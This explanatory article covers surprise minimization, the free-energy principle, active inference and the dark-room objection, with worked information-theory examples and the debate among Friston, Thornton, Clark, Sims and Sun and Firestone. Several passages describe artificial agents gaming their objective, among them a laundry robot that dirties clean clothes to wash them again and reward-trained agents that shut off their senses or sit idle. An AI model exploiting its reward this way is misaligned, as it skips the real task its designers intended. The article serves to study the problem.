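# Surprise-minimizing agents and the dark-room problem

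## Surprise, free energy and agents that act to reduce them

A surprise-minimizing agent acts to make its own observations predictable. In neuroscience and theoretical biology, this idea is part of the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that living things persist by keeping what they sense within the range that their own make-up leads them to expect. In machine learning, it is a way to train an artificial agent without setting it a task, by giving it more reward the more familiar its situation is. Both versions run into the dark-room problem. A dark, silent room contains almost nothing unpredictable, so it seems that an agent whose only aim is predictability could easily succeed by finding such a room and staying there.

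How serious the dark-room problem is depends a good deal on what "surprise" means. The word has an exact sense here that differs from the everyday one.

### Surprise and the model behind it

Suppose that a model gives each possible observation o a probability p(o). When o then occurs, its surprise (many authors write "surprisal") is

−log p(o)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An observation to which the model assigned probability 1 has a surprise of 0. The surprise is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 10 bits for 1/1024. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add up. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, gives the example of a traveller at a fork with two equally likely roads. A direction at one fork provides 1 bit of information, and directions at two forks, which single out one of four destinations, provide 2 bits.

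Surprise in this sense has little to do with being startled. People aren't startled by the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards, even though that order had one chance in 52 factorial, a surprise of about 226 bits.

Entropy is the average surprise of outcomes that follow a distribution p, when surprise is calculated from p itself: H(p) = −Σ p(o) log p(o). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, Stone calculates a surprise of 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, which average 0.47 bits when weighted by their probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when outcomes follow p but surprise is calculated from a model m, which may differ from p: −Σ p(o) log m(o). A few coin examples show how entropy and cross-entropy differ.

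| True chance of heads | Chance the model gives to heads | Entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL[p || m], which measures how far the model is from the truth and is zero only when the two agree. Average surprise is therefore the sum of the entropy and this divergence, and an agent can reduce either. It can close the gap by improving its model, which moves it up the first three rows. A system that only receives input has no other option because, as *A Measure of Information Available for Inference* notes, the environment fixes the entropy. An agent that can act can also look for a different coin. In the last row, the coin has two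 heads and the model gives heads a probability of 1, so the average surprise is zero.

Surprise is therefore always relative to a model, and the same event can have high surprise under one model and low surprise under another. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, give the example of body temperature. For a human being, 37 °C has low surprise and 10 °C has very high surprise, while a lizard has a different distribution. Being on shore has high surprise for a whale and low surprise for a person.

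### Free energy, a ceiling on surprise

An animal has to infer the state of the world from its sensory input because it can't observe that state directly. An agent's generative model is a probabilistic account of how hidden states cause observations. It assigns a probability p(s) to each hidden state s and a probability p(o|s) to each observation o given that state. Their product is the joint probability p(o, s).

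In principle, an agent can calculate the surprise of o from p(o), which is the sum of p(o, s) over every possible hidden state. In practice, there are usually too many possible states to compute this sum. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, see the central difficulty for any real agent as having to keep surprise low without being able to compute it. Their solution, borrowed from physics and machine learning, is to use a second quantity that the agent can compute.

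Let q(s) be the agent's current belief about the hidden state, right or wrong. Variational free energy is

F = Σ q(s) [log q(s) − log p(o, s)]

Everything on the right belongs to the agent: its belief, its model and its input. Now p(o, s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), where p(s|o) is the posterior, the belief that a perfect reasoner with this model would hold after seeing o. Substituting, and taking log p(o) out of the sum because it does not depend on s, gives

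F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − log p(o)

The first part is a divergence, which cannot be negative, and the second is the surprise. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and equals it only when the agent's belief is exactly the posterior.

Suppose an agent in a hut cannot see out. Its model assigns equal odds to rain and dry weather, and gives a drip from the roof a probability of 3/8 if it is raining and 1/8 if it is dry. A drip then has an overall probability of 1/4, so when one falls its surprise is 2 bits. If the agent still believes the odds of rain are even, its free energy is 2.21 bits. If it correctly updates to three to one in favour of rain, its free energy drops to 2 bits, the lowest value it can reach by changing its belief about the weather.

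In this first way of reducing free energy, which Friston calls perception, the agent changes its beliefs to fit its input. The second way is action, which changes the input. The agent patches the roof and from then on observes no drip. Under its model, that observation has a probability of 3/4 and a surprise of only 0.42 bits.

The difference between free energy and surprise matters because much of the literature conflates them. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) draws the usual conclusion from the equation, that minimizing F both corrects beliefs and suppresses surprise. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) objects to such claims because the agent minimizes an upper bound on surprise, and lowering the bound need not lower surprise itself. In the hut example, better reasoning reduced free energy by 0.21 bits but did not change the surprise of the drip.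 Bruineberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion from biology, arguing that perception only tightens the bound and that reducing surprise requires action.

An agent can also change internally in a slower way, by revising its model until drips become normal. This lowers surprise as measured by the model, but it can be fatal. Bruineberg and colleagues imagine a person with a temperature of 39.8 °C who adapts by coming to expect that temperature. The patient's prediction would be accurate, but the patient would not live long. They therefore distinguish surprise under the distribution of states in which a body can survive from surprise under what the organism's internal model currently expects. The organism's survival depends on the first, but it has access only to the second.

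### From living things to brains and actions

Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, set out the free-energy principle with two colleagues in 2006 as a theory of the brain, and later extended it to living systems in general. The argument starts from an observation few would dispute, that a living thing occupies a small part of the range of states it could be in. Fish stay in water, for example, and blood stays within narrow limits of temperature and acidity. The probability distribution over a living thing's states therefore has low entropy. This entropy equals an animal's long-run average surprise if, over a long life, the animal spends time in each state in proportion to that state's probability. So whatever persists must keep its average surprise low, and since it cannot compute surprise, it must do this by reducing free energy. *Answering Schrödinger's question* makes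 the strong claim that all biological systems maintain their integrity by minimizing variational free energy.

The first half of this argument is close to a definition of staying alive. The second half is a more substantial claim, because an organism could keep its average surprise low without anything inside it that resembles a belief. Bruineberg and colleagues accept the free energy principle but doubt that the activities of a bacterium such as *E. coli* should be called inference. Friston has compared the principle with the principle of stationary action in physics, saying that experiments cannot refute it and that one can only ask whether a given system conforms to it.

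Predictive processing makes claims that experiments can test. It is a family of theories about the brain, on which higher levels of the nervous system send down predictions of the input, lower levels send back the errors, and the brain works to make those errors small. An organism could conform to the free-energy principle without being built this way, so evidence against predictive processing would not count directly against the principle. The two meet in a piece of algebra. If the model predicts a value μ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the surprise of observing o, in natural units, is

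(o − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

For a fixed σ, surprise grows with the square of the prediction error, so reducing one reduces the other. For continuous quantities, p is a density and can exceed 1, so surprise can be negative. The second term makes surprise keep falling as σ shrinks, provided that the observations really are that steady. Under such a model, input that hardly varies produces less surprise than input that varies in a way the agent predicts well but not perfectly.

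In active inference, the free energy principle's account of action, an agent predicts what it will sense and acts to make the prediction come true, rather than first deciding what it wants and then computing how to get it. On this account, an arm rises because the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and the muscles remove the prediction error. Friston and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating an agent in an environment where all motion dies away without action or outside forces. The agent's model, however, predicted that it would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a path that loops endlessly around two centres without repeating. They gave that prediction a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so the agent could hardly revise it and had to change its movements instead. The agent drove itself round the loops and kept to them when the researchers pushed it with random forces. With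 its actions switched off, it drifted about the resting point.

In that simulation, the agent's expectation served as its goal. In the same paper, an agent with no notion of reward solves the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a weak car must first back away from a hill to gather the speed to climb it. In later versions of active inference, agents choose between whole plans using a score called expected free energy, which also favours plans from which the agent would learn something.

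### Reward from inside the agent

The other line of work begins with reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step, the agent chooses an action using its policy, a rule that links states of the environment to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, such as a finished game or a limit on the number of steps. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In a maze, the state might be the agent's position, the actions steps in four directions, and the reward 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else.

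A reward of that sort comes from success at a task, and it can be so rare that an untrained agent never receives it. Researchers have therefore supplemented or replaced it with intrinsic rewards, which the training program computes from the agent's own experience or model. Most of these favour novelty. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 used prediction errors directly as rewards. The worse the agent's model predicts the next observation, the larger its reward, so the agent goes where it has something to learn.

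Such an agent is known to be drawn to noise. A television that shows random pictures never becomes predictable, and *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that even an agent with a perfect model would seek the transitions with the highest entropy. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested Schmidhuber's original reward in a grid world where one half was predictable and the other half was pure noise. The agent's average error on the predictable half ended at 7.11, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

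Reversing the sign of the reward produces an agent that receives log p(o), the negative of surprise, and so does best when its observations are ones its model already gave high probability. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), inspired by the free-energy principle, trained agents on a reward of this form. Random noise does not attract such an agent. The researchers wrote the Lorenz path into Friston's simulated agent in advance, whereas this kind of agent may have to learn its model solely from its past observations, which depend on its own actions.

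## The dark-room objection

An agent that learns its model from its own past observations can make that model accurate either by learning the world well or by arranging to see very little of it. According to the dark-room objection, seeing very little is easier and, for an agent with no other aim, works better.

As an argument against a theory of animals, the objection has four steps:

1. An animal acts only to keep its surprise low.
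2. Surprise is lowest where observations vary least.
3. So an animal will find such a place, if it can, and stay there.
4. Animals do nothing of the sort, and one that did would die without food or offspring.

The critic concludes that surprise alone can't be what drives animals. For artificial agents, the argument ends at step 3 with a prediction that an agent rewarded only for low surprise will settle in the dullest place it can reach. Both versions rely mainly on step 2, and whether that step is true depends on the agent's model.

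### Two rooms

Suppose an agent can move freely between two rooms. At every step, the lit room shows one of four pictures, each with probability 1/4, and the dark room shows only black. The agent starts with no expectations about either room. It counts what it has seen and uses the frequencies as its model.

In the lit room, the frequencies settle at 1/4 for each picture, so the agent's surprise is 2 bits per step. In the dark room, the frequency of black settles at 1, and the agent's surprise is 0. Because its model of the lit room is already correct, the 2 bits are all entropy, and learning more about the pictures wouldn't reduce them. The agent can avoid them only by leaving the lit room, so it stays in the dark one.

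The first few steps are more complicated, because an observation with a count of zero would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. A common remedy is to start the count of each of the five possible observations at one. The first black observation then has a surprise of 2.3 bits, and the second 1.6. Over 100 steps, an agent that never leaves the dark room accumulates 22 bits of surprise, compared with about 212 in the lit room if each picture appears 25 times.

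The agent's choice also depends on its past. After 100 steps in the lit room, it has come to expect pictures. Its first black observation carries 6.7 bits of surprise, compared with about 2 for another picture, and black becomes less surprising than a picture only after 34 steps in the dark. The agent's total surprise falls below what it would have been in the lit room after about 100 steps. An agent that looks one step ahead will therefore never leave the lit room, but one that plans far enough ahead will, because it can foresee that it will get used to the dark.

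### Entropy within states and between them

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, where they set a surprise-seeking policy against a surprise-reducing one, prove a general version of this result. They start from the entropy of an agent's observations, which equals its average surprise once its model fits what it sees, and split it into two parts:

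H(o) = E[H(o|s)] + H(s)

Here s is the agent's state, such as which of the two rooms it is in. H(o|s) is the entropy of the observations within a single state, and E averages it over states, weighted by the time the agent spends in each. H(s) is the entropy of the state itself.

The equation holds when no two states can produce the same observation. One can learn both s and o by learning the state first and then the observation, so their joint entropy is H(s) + E[H(o|s)]. If the observation always reveals the state, o alone determines both, so H(o) equals the same sum.

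For the two rooms, the entropy in bits per step depends on how the agent divides its time:

| Share of time in the dark room | Entropy within rooms | Entropy from moving between rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One fifth | 1.60 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Nine tenths | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can thus lower its entropy by choosing states with more predictable observations, which reduces E[H(o|s)], or by visiting fewer states, which reduces H(s). Variety adds the same amount of entropy whether it comes from within a room or from the agent moving about. An agent that divides its time equally between the rooms has an entropy of 2 bits per step, the same as if it had stayed with the pictures.

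The total is lowest when the agent picks the state whose own entropy is smallest and never leaves, because both parts are then as small as they can be. Fickinger and colleagues describe this as being "stuck in a dark room", and formally define a dark room as a state whose H(o|s) is the smallest in the environment. Brightness doesn't matter under this definition, so a bright room with one unchanging picture can qualify just as a black room can. The definition is relative, so if every room flickers, the dark room is the one that flickers least. If there are two equally dark rooms, one black and one white, dividing time equally between them adds 1 bit per step to the total, so the agent does better to stay in one.

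The condition about shared observations isn't very important. If one of the four pictures were plain black, the agent couldn't always tell which room it was in, and its average surprise when it spent equal time in each would drop from 2 bits a step to 1.55. Staying in the dark would still produce none. A more important limitation is that a model based on frequencies ignores order. If the lit room showed its pictures in a fixed rotation, the counting agent would still average 2 bits of surprise a step there. An agent that could learn the sequence would soon have no surprise in the lit room, and so no reason to prefer the dark.

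### Thornton's dilemma

The worry is older than the free-energy principle. In 1992, the mathematician David Mumford suggested that the cortex works toward predicting the world perfectly, and compared success to nirvana. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, regards this as the original formulation of the dark-room problem, though Mumford offered it as an observation, not an objection. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, traces the problem back to Sigmund Freud, who in 1895 adopted Gustav Fechner's idea that the mind works to minimize a quantity, roughly its level of excitation. Freud then had to add a "reality principle" to handle much the same difficulty.

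The argument with Friston began over models. Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, pointed out in a short comment on Friston's theory, *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010), that any sensory data have several possible causes and that inspecting the data can't settle which is right. The theory also had no rule for what range of causes a brain can represent. It therefore seemed to Thornton that agents could form an internal structure to match their environment only if they already had one. He also asked what free energy explains that surprise does not. Friston replied in *Some free energy puzzles resolved* (2010) that prior beliefs settle ambiguous cases, that natural selection can be regarded as shaping the models themselves, and that an agent can calculate free energy but not surprise.

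Two years later, the philosopher Andy Clark joined them. By then, critics had repeatedly raised the puzzle of the dark room. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents their disagreement as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Thornton, the information theorist, imagines arriving at a football match and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. A spectator might decide that this is an athletics meeting and stop being surprised. But surprise has to be calculated from some interpretation of the scene, so reducing surprise can't explain how the spectator came to have an interpretation at all. One way to avoid this problem is to suppose that agents don't interpret their input, and take their probabilities from how often different data arrive. The counting agent in the two rooms works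 this way. Thornton likewise concludes that such an agent should block out its senses, or go to the nearest dark room and never move again.

The alternative is to credit agents with a richer interpretation. A theorist can then avoid the dark-room problem by giving the agent a model in which darkness is very improbable. Thornton's dilemma is that surprise-minimizing agents behave stupidly without a substantive model, but letting theorists choose any model makes the hypothesis true by definition, because any behaviour can then count as reducing surprise.

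To show how much the choice of model matters, Thornton describes four robots that film football matches. All four minimize surprise and receive an image with a pink blob in the top-right corner.

- MIN1 calculates probabilities from how light falls on solid objects. It finds pink rather unlikely and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view.
- MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself, in which blobs are normal, and does nothing.
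- MIN3 expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture. It wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 has a model that includes the rules of football and the behaviour of real objects. It identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Thornton's two options aren't the only ones. A theorist could work out an animal's model from evidence other than the behaviour in question, such as its physiology or its ancestors' habitat, and the theory would then make predictions that could fail. Clark makes the related point that if the robots had to compete to survive, selection would limit how they could measure surprise. Friston answers the objection by saying that evolution has given most animals models under which a dark room is surprising. His answer needs independent evidence of this kind to avoid the charge that it is true by definition.

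The charge is less serious for engineers, who write the model down and know what it contains. But the robots show that engineers need to be careful too, because the goal of minimizing surprise determines very little about what a machine will do until someone chooses its model.

### Going somewhere quiet, shutting off the senses, doing nothing

"Staying in a dark room" can refer to several different behaviours. One is going somewhere quiet, which is possible only if such a place exists and the agent can find it, get there and remain.

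An agent in the lit room could close its eyes instead of looking for a dark room. It would then see black at every step, and its surprise would be 0 bits even though the pictures kept changing. This works as well as a dark room if the designer calculates surprise from the agent's observations. But closing its eyes would not reduce surprise calculated from the full state of the environment, which includes the pictures.

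Fickinger and colleagues explain that a surprise-minimizing agent in a low-entropy environment can satisfy its objective by doing nothing, so it doesn't need to learn any behaviour. As MIN2 illustrates, an agent can also stay still when a lot is happening around it if its model is too crude to register the activity.

Because of these differences, a remedy for one behaviour may not prevent another. Adding disturbances to an environment can increase the surprise an idle agent experiences, and removing every quiet corner makes it pointless to look for one, but neither measure stops an agent from closing its eyes.

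### The case against predictive processing

Philosophers and psychologists later used the dark room against predictive processing. That theory is more vulnerable to the objection than the free-energy principle because it proposes a mechanism, so its defenders can't reply that they are only describing whatever survives. Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that a person could "hack" prediction-error minimization by moving to a place where nothing happens.

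Sun and Firestone grant that hunger would drive the person out of the dark room, but deny that prediction error explains why. They cite Klein's remark that someone lying there with closed eyes would get hungrier and hungrier and then die, and could predict all of it. If only prediction errors motivate people, a hunger pang they fully predicted gives them no reason to get up. Two groups of researchers, one of which included Friston and Clark, replied to the article. Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*.

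Researchers disagree about how serious the objection is. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, Clark (2015) considers the simplest version resolved but leaves open whether human desires, including those for play and novelty, are really predictions or something the theory has to add. Klein thinks the problem is serious, and that the solutions available within predictive coding either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) study the problem with a simulated agent and trace it mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world.

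Some writers now use the term more loosely. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies it to any artificial agent that finds a high-reward state and tries to remain there, such as a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to wash them again. The robot exploits its objective, as the agent in the dark does. But it stays active, and its reward does not favour predictability, so it is an example of the wider problem of badly chosen rewards.

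### Three complaints in one

Critics of surprise minimization want different things explained. Sims separates three complaints, about the surroundings an agent seeks, its exploration, and the theory's empirical content.

The most familiar form of the objection concerns the agent's surroundings. If every stimulus is at least slightly surprising, an agent that acts only to reduce surprise should try to eliminate all stimuli. A defender has to name another place, such as the animal's normal habitat, and explain why surprise is lower there than in a dark room.

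Even a good answer to that question may not explain exploration. If the two-room agent came to prefer the lit room, it might watch the same four pictures forever and never try the door to a third room, whereas animals play, explore and take advantage of unexpected luck. Sims quotes examples from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether the first amphibian to leave the water should dive back in, and whether a person who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. What is probable for an agent can differ from what is good for it, and a theory that replaces desires with predictions has to explain the difference.

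One way to account for exploration is to suppose that evolution has led animals to expect themselves to explore. But a defender who can add an expectation for every awkward behaviour returns to Thornton's dilemma, and invites the complaint that the theory lacks empirical content. As Sims notes, it isn't enough to object that the theory is unfalsifiable. The link between biological function and natural selection also looks true by definition, yet almost nobody denies that natural selection is an empirical theory. Klein makes the more convincing complaint that a tautology may give people a reason to believe something but doesn't explain why things happen.

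The dark-room objection does not apply to every predictive theory. Sims points out that a theory of perception alone avoids it, because such a theory makes no claim about what moves an agent to act. A theory that combines prediction with another process, such as reward-seeking by trial and error, can also avoid the objection if that other process supplies the agent's motives. However, it then no longer explains perception and action by a single principle, which was much of the appeal of the predictive approach.

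A defender of the single principle can still question three assumptions in the two-room example. First, the agent learns its model only from experience. If it also had expectations from evolution or a designer, black might keep surprising it no matter how often it appeared. Second, the agent counts only the immediate surprise of each observation. It gets no credit for learning something new or getting better at prediction, so it has no reason to open the door to a third room. Third, the dark room never changes on its own. If the roof leaked or someone kept switching on the light, the agent would have to act to keep its surprise at zero.

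## The reply from prior expectations, and whether it is circular

A creature with firm expectations might never get used to the dark, unlike one whose expectations depend only on how often it has seen things. For a creature that keeps expecting light, food and movement, every hour in a dark room contradicts its model. Friston gave this answer in the 2012 dialogue, and it has become a standard reply to the dark-room objection.

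### Surprise under the creature's own model

In the dialogue by Friston and colleagues, Friston distinguishes between H(s) and H(s|m), where s stands for sensations, not hidden states. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations, which a dark room minimizes. H(s|m) is the average surprise of the same sensations under m, the model that the creature embodies. Friston calls both of them entropies, but H(s|m) is a cross-entropy. If the model gives black a probability of 1/32, a room that is always black has an entropy of 0, but the creature's surprise is 5 bits at every step.

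Because the free-energy principle concerns H(s|m), Friston concludes that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that evolution or development has fitted to live in one. He cites troglophiles, animals that have evolved to live in places like caves. Clark adds that for some species the best way of life might be to find a dark place with plenty of nutrients and stay there. The reply therefore implies that dark rooms are surprising to some creatures and not to others, and it predicts that a cave beetle and a swallow will behave differently in the same room.

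Friston compares the dark room to a football ground that a spectator finds empty on arrival. Very little is happening, yet the spectator is surprised until they find an explanation, such as having come a day early. The explanation removes the surprise without the spectator having to leave. This is a weakness in the reply, because an expectation then keeps a creature out of a dark room only if the creature can't explain the darkness.

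Expectations about the body are harder to dismiss. In their 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues report that friends who hear about the theory always ask whether they should close their eyes or head for a dark room. Their reply is that this describes going to bed well but can't last, because dehydration or low blood sugar will eventually produce surprising states. Sims develops this point in *The Problems with Prediction*, arguing that the objection considers only what reaches the eyes and ears, while the brain also receives signals about temperature, heart rate and glucose. On this account, the brain predicts healthy values for these signals, and a person feels departures from those values as hunger or thirst.

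Suppose that a creature expects a body temperature of 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and never revises this expectation. If surprise grows with the square of the error, a temperature of 35 °C is 11.5 bits more surprising than one of 37 °C. Suppose also that the dark room is cold and the lit room is warm, and that the sights of the lit room add 2 bits more surprise per step than the dark. Once the creature has cooled by more than 0.83 °C, the lit room is less surprising overall, so it goes there. When it has warmed up, the dark room is again less surprising. An expected body temperature therefore explains why the creature visits the lit room, but not why it would want to stay there.

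Friston traces such expectations to selection. He holds that living things minimize surprise through perception and action from moment to moment, through learning over a lifetime, and through evolution over generations. He uses "model" so broadly that even the wavelengths an eye responds to count as an assumption about the light it will meet. Sims explains why learning can't supply all of these assumptions. Animals of different species can share an environment and its regularities, but only some seek out the dark, so the difference has to be innate.

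### The two rooms with a fixed model

A simple test of the reply uses the two rooms, one with four equally likely pictures and one that is always black. This time the creature never changes its model.

| Probability of black | Probability of light | Surprise in the dark (bits) | Surprise in the light (bits) | Where the creature stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.24 for each picture | 4.64 | 2.06 | Lit room |
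| 0.20 | 0.20 for each picture | 2.32 | 2.32 | Either |
| 0.30 | 0.175 for each picture | 1.74 | 2.51 | Dark room |
| 0.30 | 0.70 for "light" as a whole | 1.74 | 0.51 | Lit room |

In the first row, the reply works as Friston intends. The dark room still has zero entropy, but the creature is more than twice as surprised there as in the lit room, so it leaves.

The third row is less favourable. This creature expects light 70% of the time but does best by never leaving the dark, because the expected light is spread over four pictures, each less probable than black. If the creature lived exactly as its model predicts, with 30% of its time in the dark, its average surprise would be 2.28 bits. Staying in the dark lowers this to 1.74 bits. Minimizing average surprise therefore leads an agent to the single most probable observation rather than to the mix of observations it expects.

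The problem gets worse with more pictures. If the lit room had 99 of them, a creature that expected darkness only 2% of the time would still prefer the dark room, where its surprise would be 5.6 bits rather than 6.7. Real daylight is far more varied, and many animals spend a good part of their lives in darkness. The fourth row of the table shows that the result also depends heavily on how the model categorizes what it senses. Even if two creatures expect light equally often, one that registers only "light" and "dark" leaves the dark room, while one that can tell the pictures apart stays.

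A defender can repair this in two ways. One is to give the creature expectations about sequences. An animal that expects light after night will find darkness very improbable in the morning, however common it is overall. Friston seems to have this in mind when he says that models selected in a changing world must themselves move through many sensory states. His simulated agent that travels round a Lorenz attractor has an expectation of this kind.

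The other repair is to have the agent minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its actual observations from the expected ones. This divergence is the average surprise minus the entropy of what the agent observes, so an agent that minimizes it is no longer simply minimizing surprise. For the creature in the third row, the divergence is 1.74 bits if it stays in the dark, 0.51 if it stays in the light, and zero if it divides its time as expected. Active inference uses a similar divergence when scoring plans by expected free energy.

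### A goal written as a prior

The mountain-car simulation by Friston and colleagues shows how an expectation can serve as a goal. The valley below the hill resembles a dark room because a car that does nothing comes to rest at the bottom, where its observations hardly change.

The researchers first decided that the car should end up at rest on top of the hill. They added artificial forces to the landscape and adjusted them until they alone would carry a car to that spot. An untrained agent then rode through the landscape for 16 trials. In each trial, the researchers gave the car a random push and didn't let the agent act, so it could only learn how the car moved. By the end, the agent expected the car to travel to the top of the hill.

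For the test, the researchers turned off the artificial forces and further learning, and let the agent use the engine. The car no longer moved as the agent's model predicted, and the agent acted to remove the error. It backed up the opposite slope, gathered speed, climbed the hill and then used a little force to avoid sliding back down. It did the same when the researchers added a simulated wind.

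The researchers also gradually reduced the agent's confidence in its expectation. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. With less confidence it kept rocking at the bottom of the valley, and with even less it just let gravity move it. An expectation works as a goal only while the agent trusts it more than the evidence against it. Switching off learning may have mattered for the same reason, since an agent that kept learning might have come to expect the ordinary landscape.

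The simulation shows that a goal can take the form of a prior, but not that minimizing surprise produces the goal. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that critics could accuse them of doing all the hard work when they designed the training landscape, and they write that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a later version of the task in which the agent receives a cost function directly and finds its goal almost immediately.

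### Whether selection settles the model

No researcher designs a training landscape for animals, so natural selection has to take the researcher's place. Thornton's four camera robots behave differently because their models differ, which raises the question of how selection could do this. Friston replies in the 2012 dialogue that there can be infinitely many such robots, but that only one will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a robot designer will select it.

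Clark objects that one must first decide what job the robots are for and over what period to average, and he doesn't see how the free-energy principle determines either. Friston answers that the only job is to keep free energy low over time. Clark then asks which of the many animals in a wood is optimal. Friston replies that one could rank them by their average surprise if one could measure their sensations.

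However, ranking agents by average surprise puts the wrong one first. MIN2, which treats blobs as normal, has very little surprise, while MIN4, which understands football, has extremely high surprise when an elephant appears on the pitch. By Friston's criterion, MIN2 is the better robot, at least on that occasion. The same problem arises with the two rooms. A creature that expects only black and stays in the dark has an average surprise of 0 bits, while the lowest average possible in the lit room is 2 bits. If selection favoured low surprise alone, it would favour creatures adapted to the dark room.

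Friston can reply that a creature that starves in the dark keeps its surprise low only briefly, and he says that such animals have higher average surprise and lower fitness. But average surprise over a short life can be low, and a dead animal makes no further observations that could raise it. Its death counts as surprising only under a model that already treats death as improbable.

Klein raises a related problem in the notes to *What do predictive coders want?*. A change in the environment can make an organism sterile without killing it, so a badly adapted organism can go on existing. Natural selection also requires reproduction, which, as far as Klein knows, the free-energy principle barely addresses. Ordinary natural selection seems a better explanation of a swallow's expectation of light. The swallow's ancestors found food and bred in the light, and selection favored them for that rather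 than for low surprise.

This makes the reply less sweeping but also less circular. In the dialogue, Friston admits a tautology and calls it deliberate: dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, just as animals are here because they are fit and are fit because they are here. This tautology can't explain why any particular animal leaves a dark room, but a claim about what the animal expects can, provided that the evidence for the claim doesn't come from the fact that the animal leaves.

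Circadian rhythms show what such evidence could look like. Sims describes cyanobacteria, which photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen by night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Their internal clock keeps a period of about 24 hours without outside cues, though light can reset it. Sims treats the clock's period as a prior and a mismatch with the light as a prediction error. A biologist can measure that period in constant conditions and then predict what the cells will do when day and night change. Research Sims cites also identified part of the clock's mechanism in fruit flies, a gene whose protein builds up and shuts the gene down over a cycle of roughly a day.

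Body temperature and blood sugar allow similar measurements, but it is much harder to say how to measure a person's expectation of not lingering in dark rooms.

### Predicting that one will leave

Sun and Firestone criticize the appeal to that expectation. They grant that it solves the immediate problem. If people predict that they won't linger in dark rooms, then staying in one produces prediction error and leaving removes it. But they worry that the same move can explain any behavior. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

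Sun and Firestone see a parallel in the history of psychology. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by the rewards that follow it, which he called reinforcement. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music alone, although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could cover any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to explanations based on predictions about oneself.

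They also ask why a prediction should lead to action at all. Suppose you are thirsty and predict that you will drink. You can remove the error by drinking, or by predicting that you won't drink, which may be easier. A defender could say that some predictions are impossible to revise. But people go without water when it is unsafe or when fasting for religious reasons. The defender could add exceptions to the prediction, but it is unclear how a fixed, innate prediction could contain an exception for a religious fast, and with enough exceptions the prediction would merely describe what people do.

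In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that useful predictions are optimistic. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. Whether an agent acts or changes its mind depends on precision, the confidence it gives to each prediction and piece of evidence. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, and others acquire it through habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has higher precision than the predictions about food.

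Precision has effects that experimenters can look for, so this answer does more than rename the behaviour. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite experiments on placebo pain relief in which the effect depended on how confidently people expected relief, and reached as far as the spinal cord. These experiments support the claim that expectations can change bodily responses, but they don't show that every goal is an expectation.

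Sun and Firestone respond by adding an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to the room, which they then call the Homeostatic Room. All of the predictions about the body now come true, but Sun and Firestone doubt that anyone would stay. If a defender of the theory adds optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, Sun and Firestone ask what makes these optimistic. An ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation and someone else for a feast. A prediction counts as optimistic because it matches what the person wants, so they conclude that the theory has reintroduced desires under the name of predictions.

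Their other example concerns pessimism. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If people act to fulfil their predictions, this one should make the person drink more. A defender could account for the precautions by saying that the prediction of drinking too much has low precision where it matters for action, while a prediction of staying sober has high precision. But unless someone can measure those precisions independently, the defender will assign the high one to whatever the person turns out to want.

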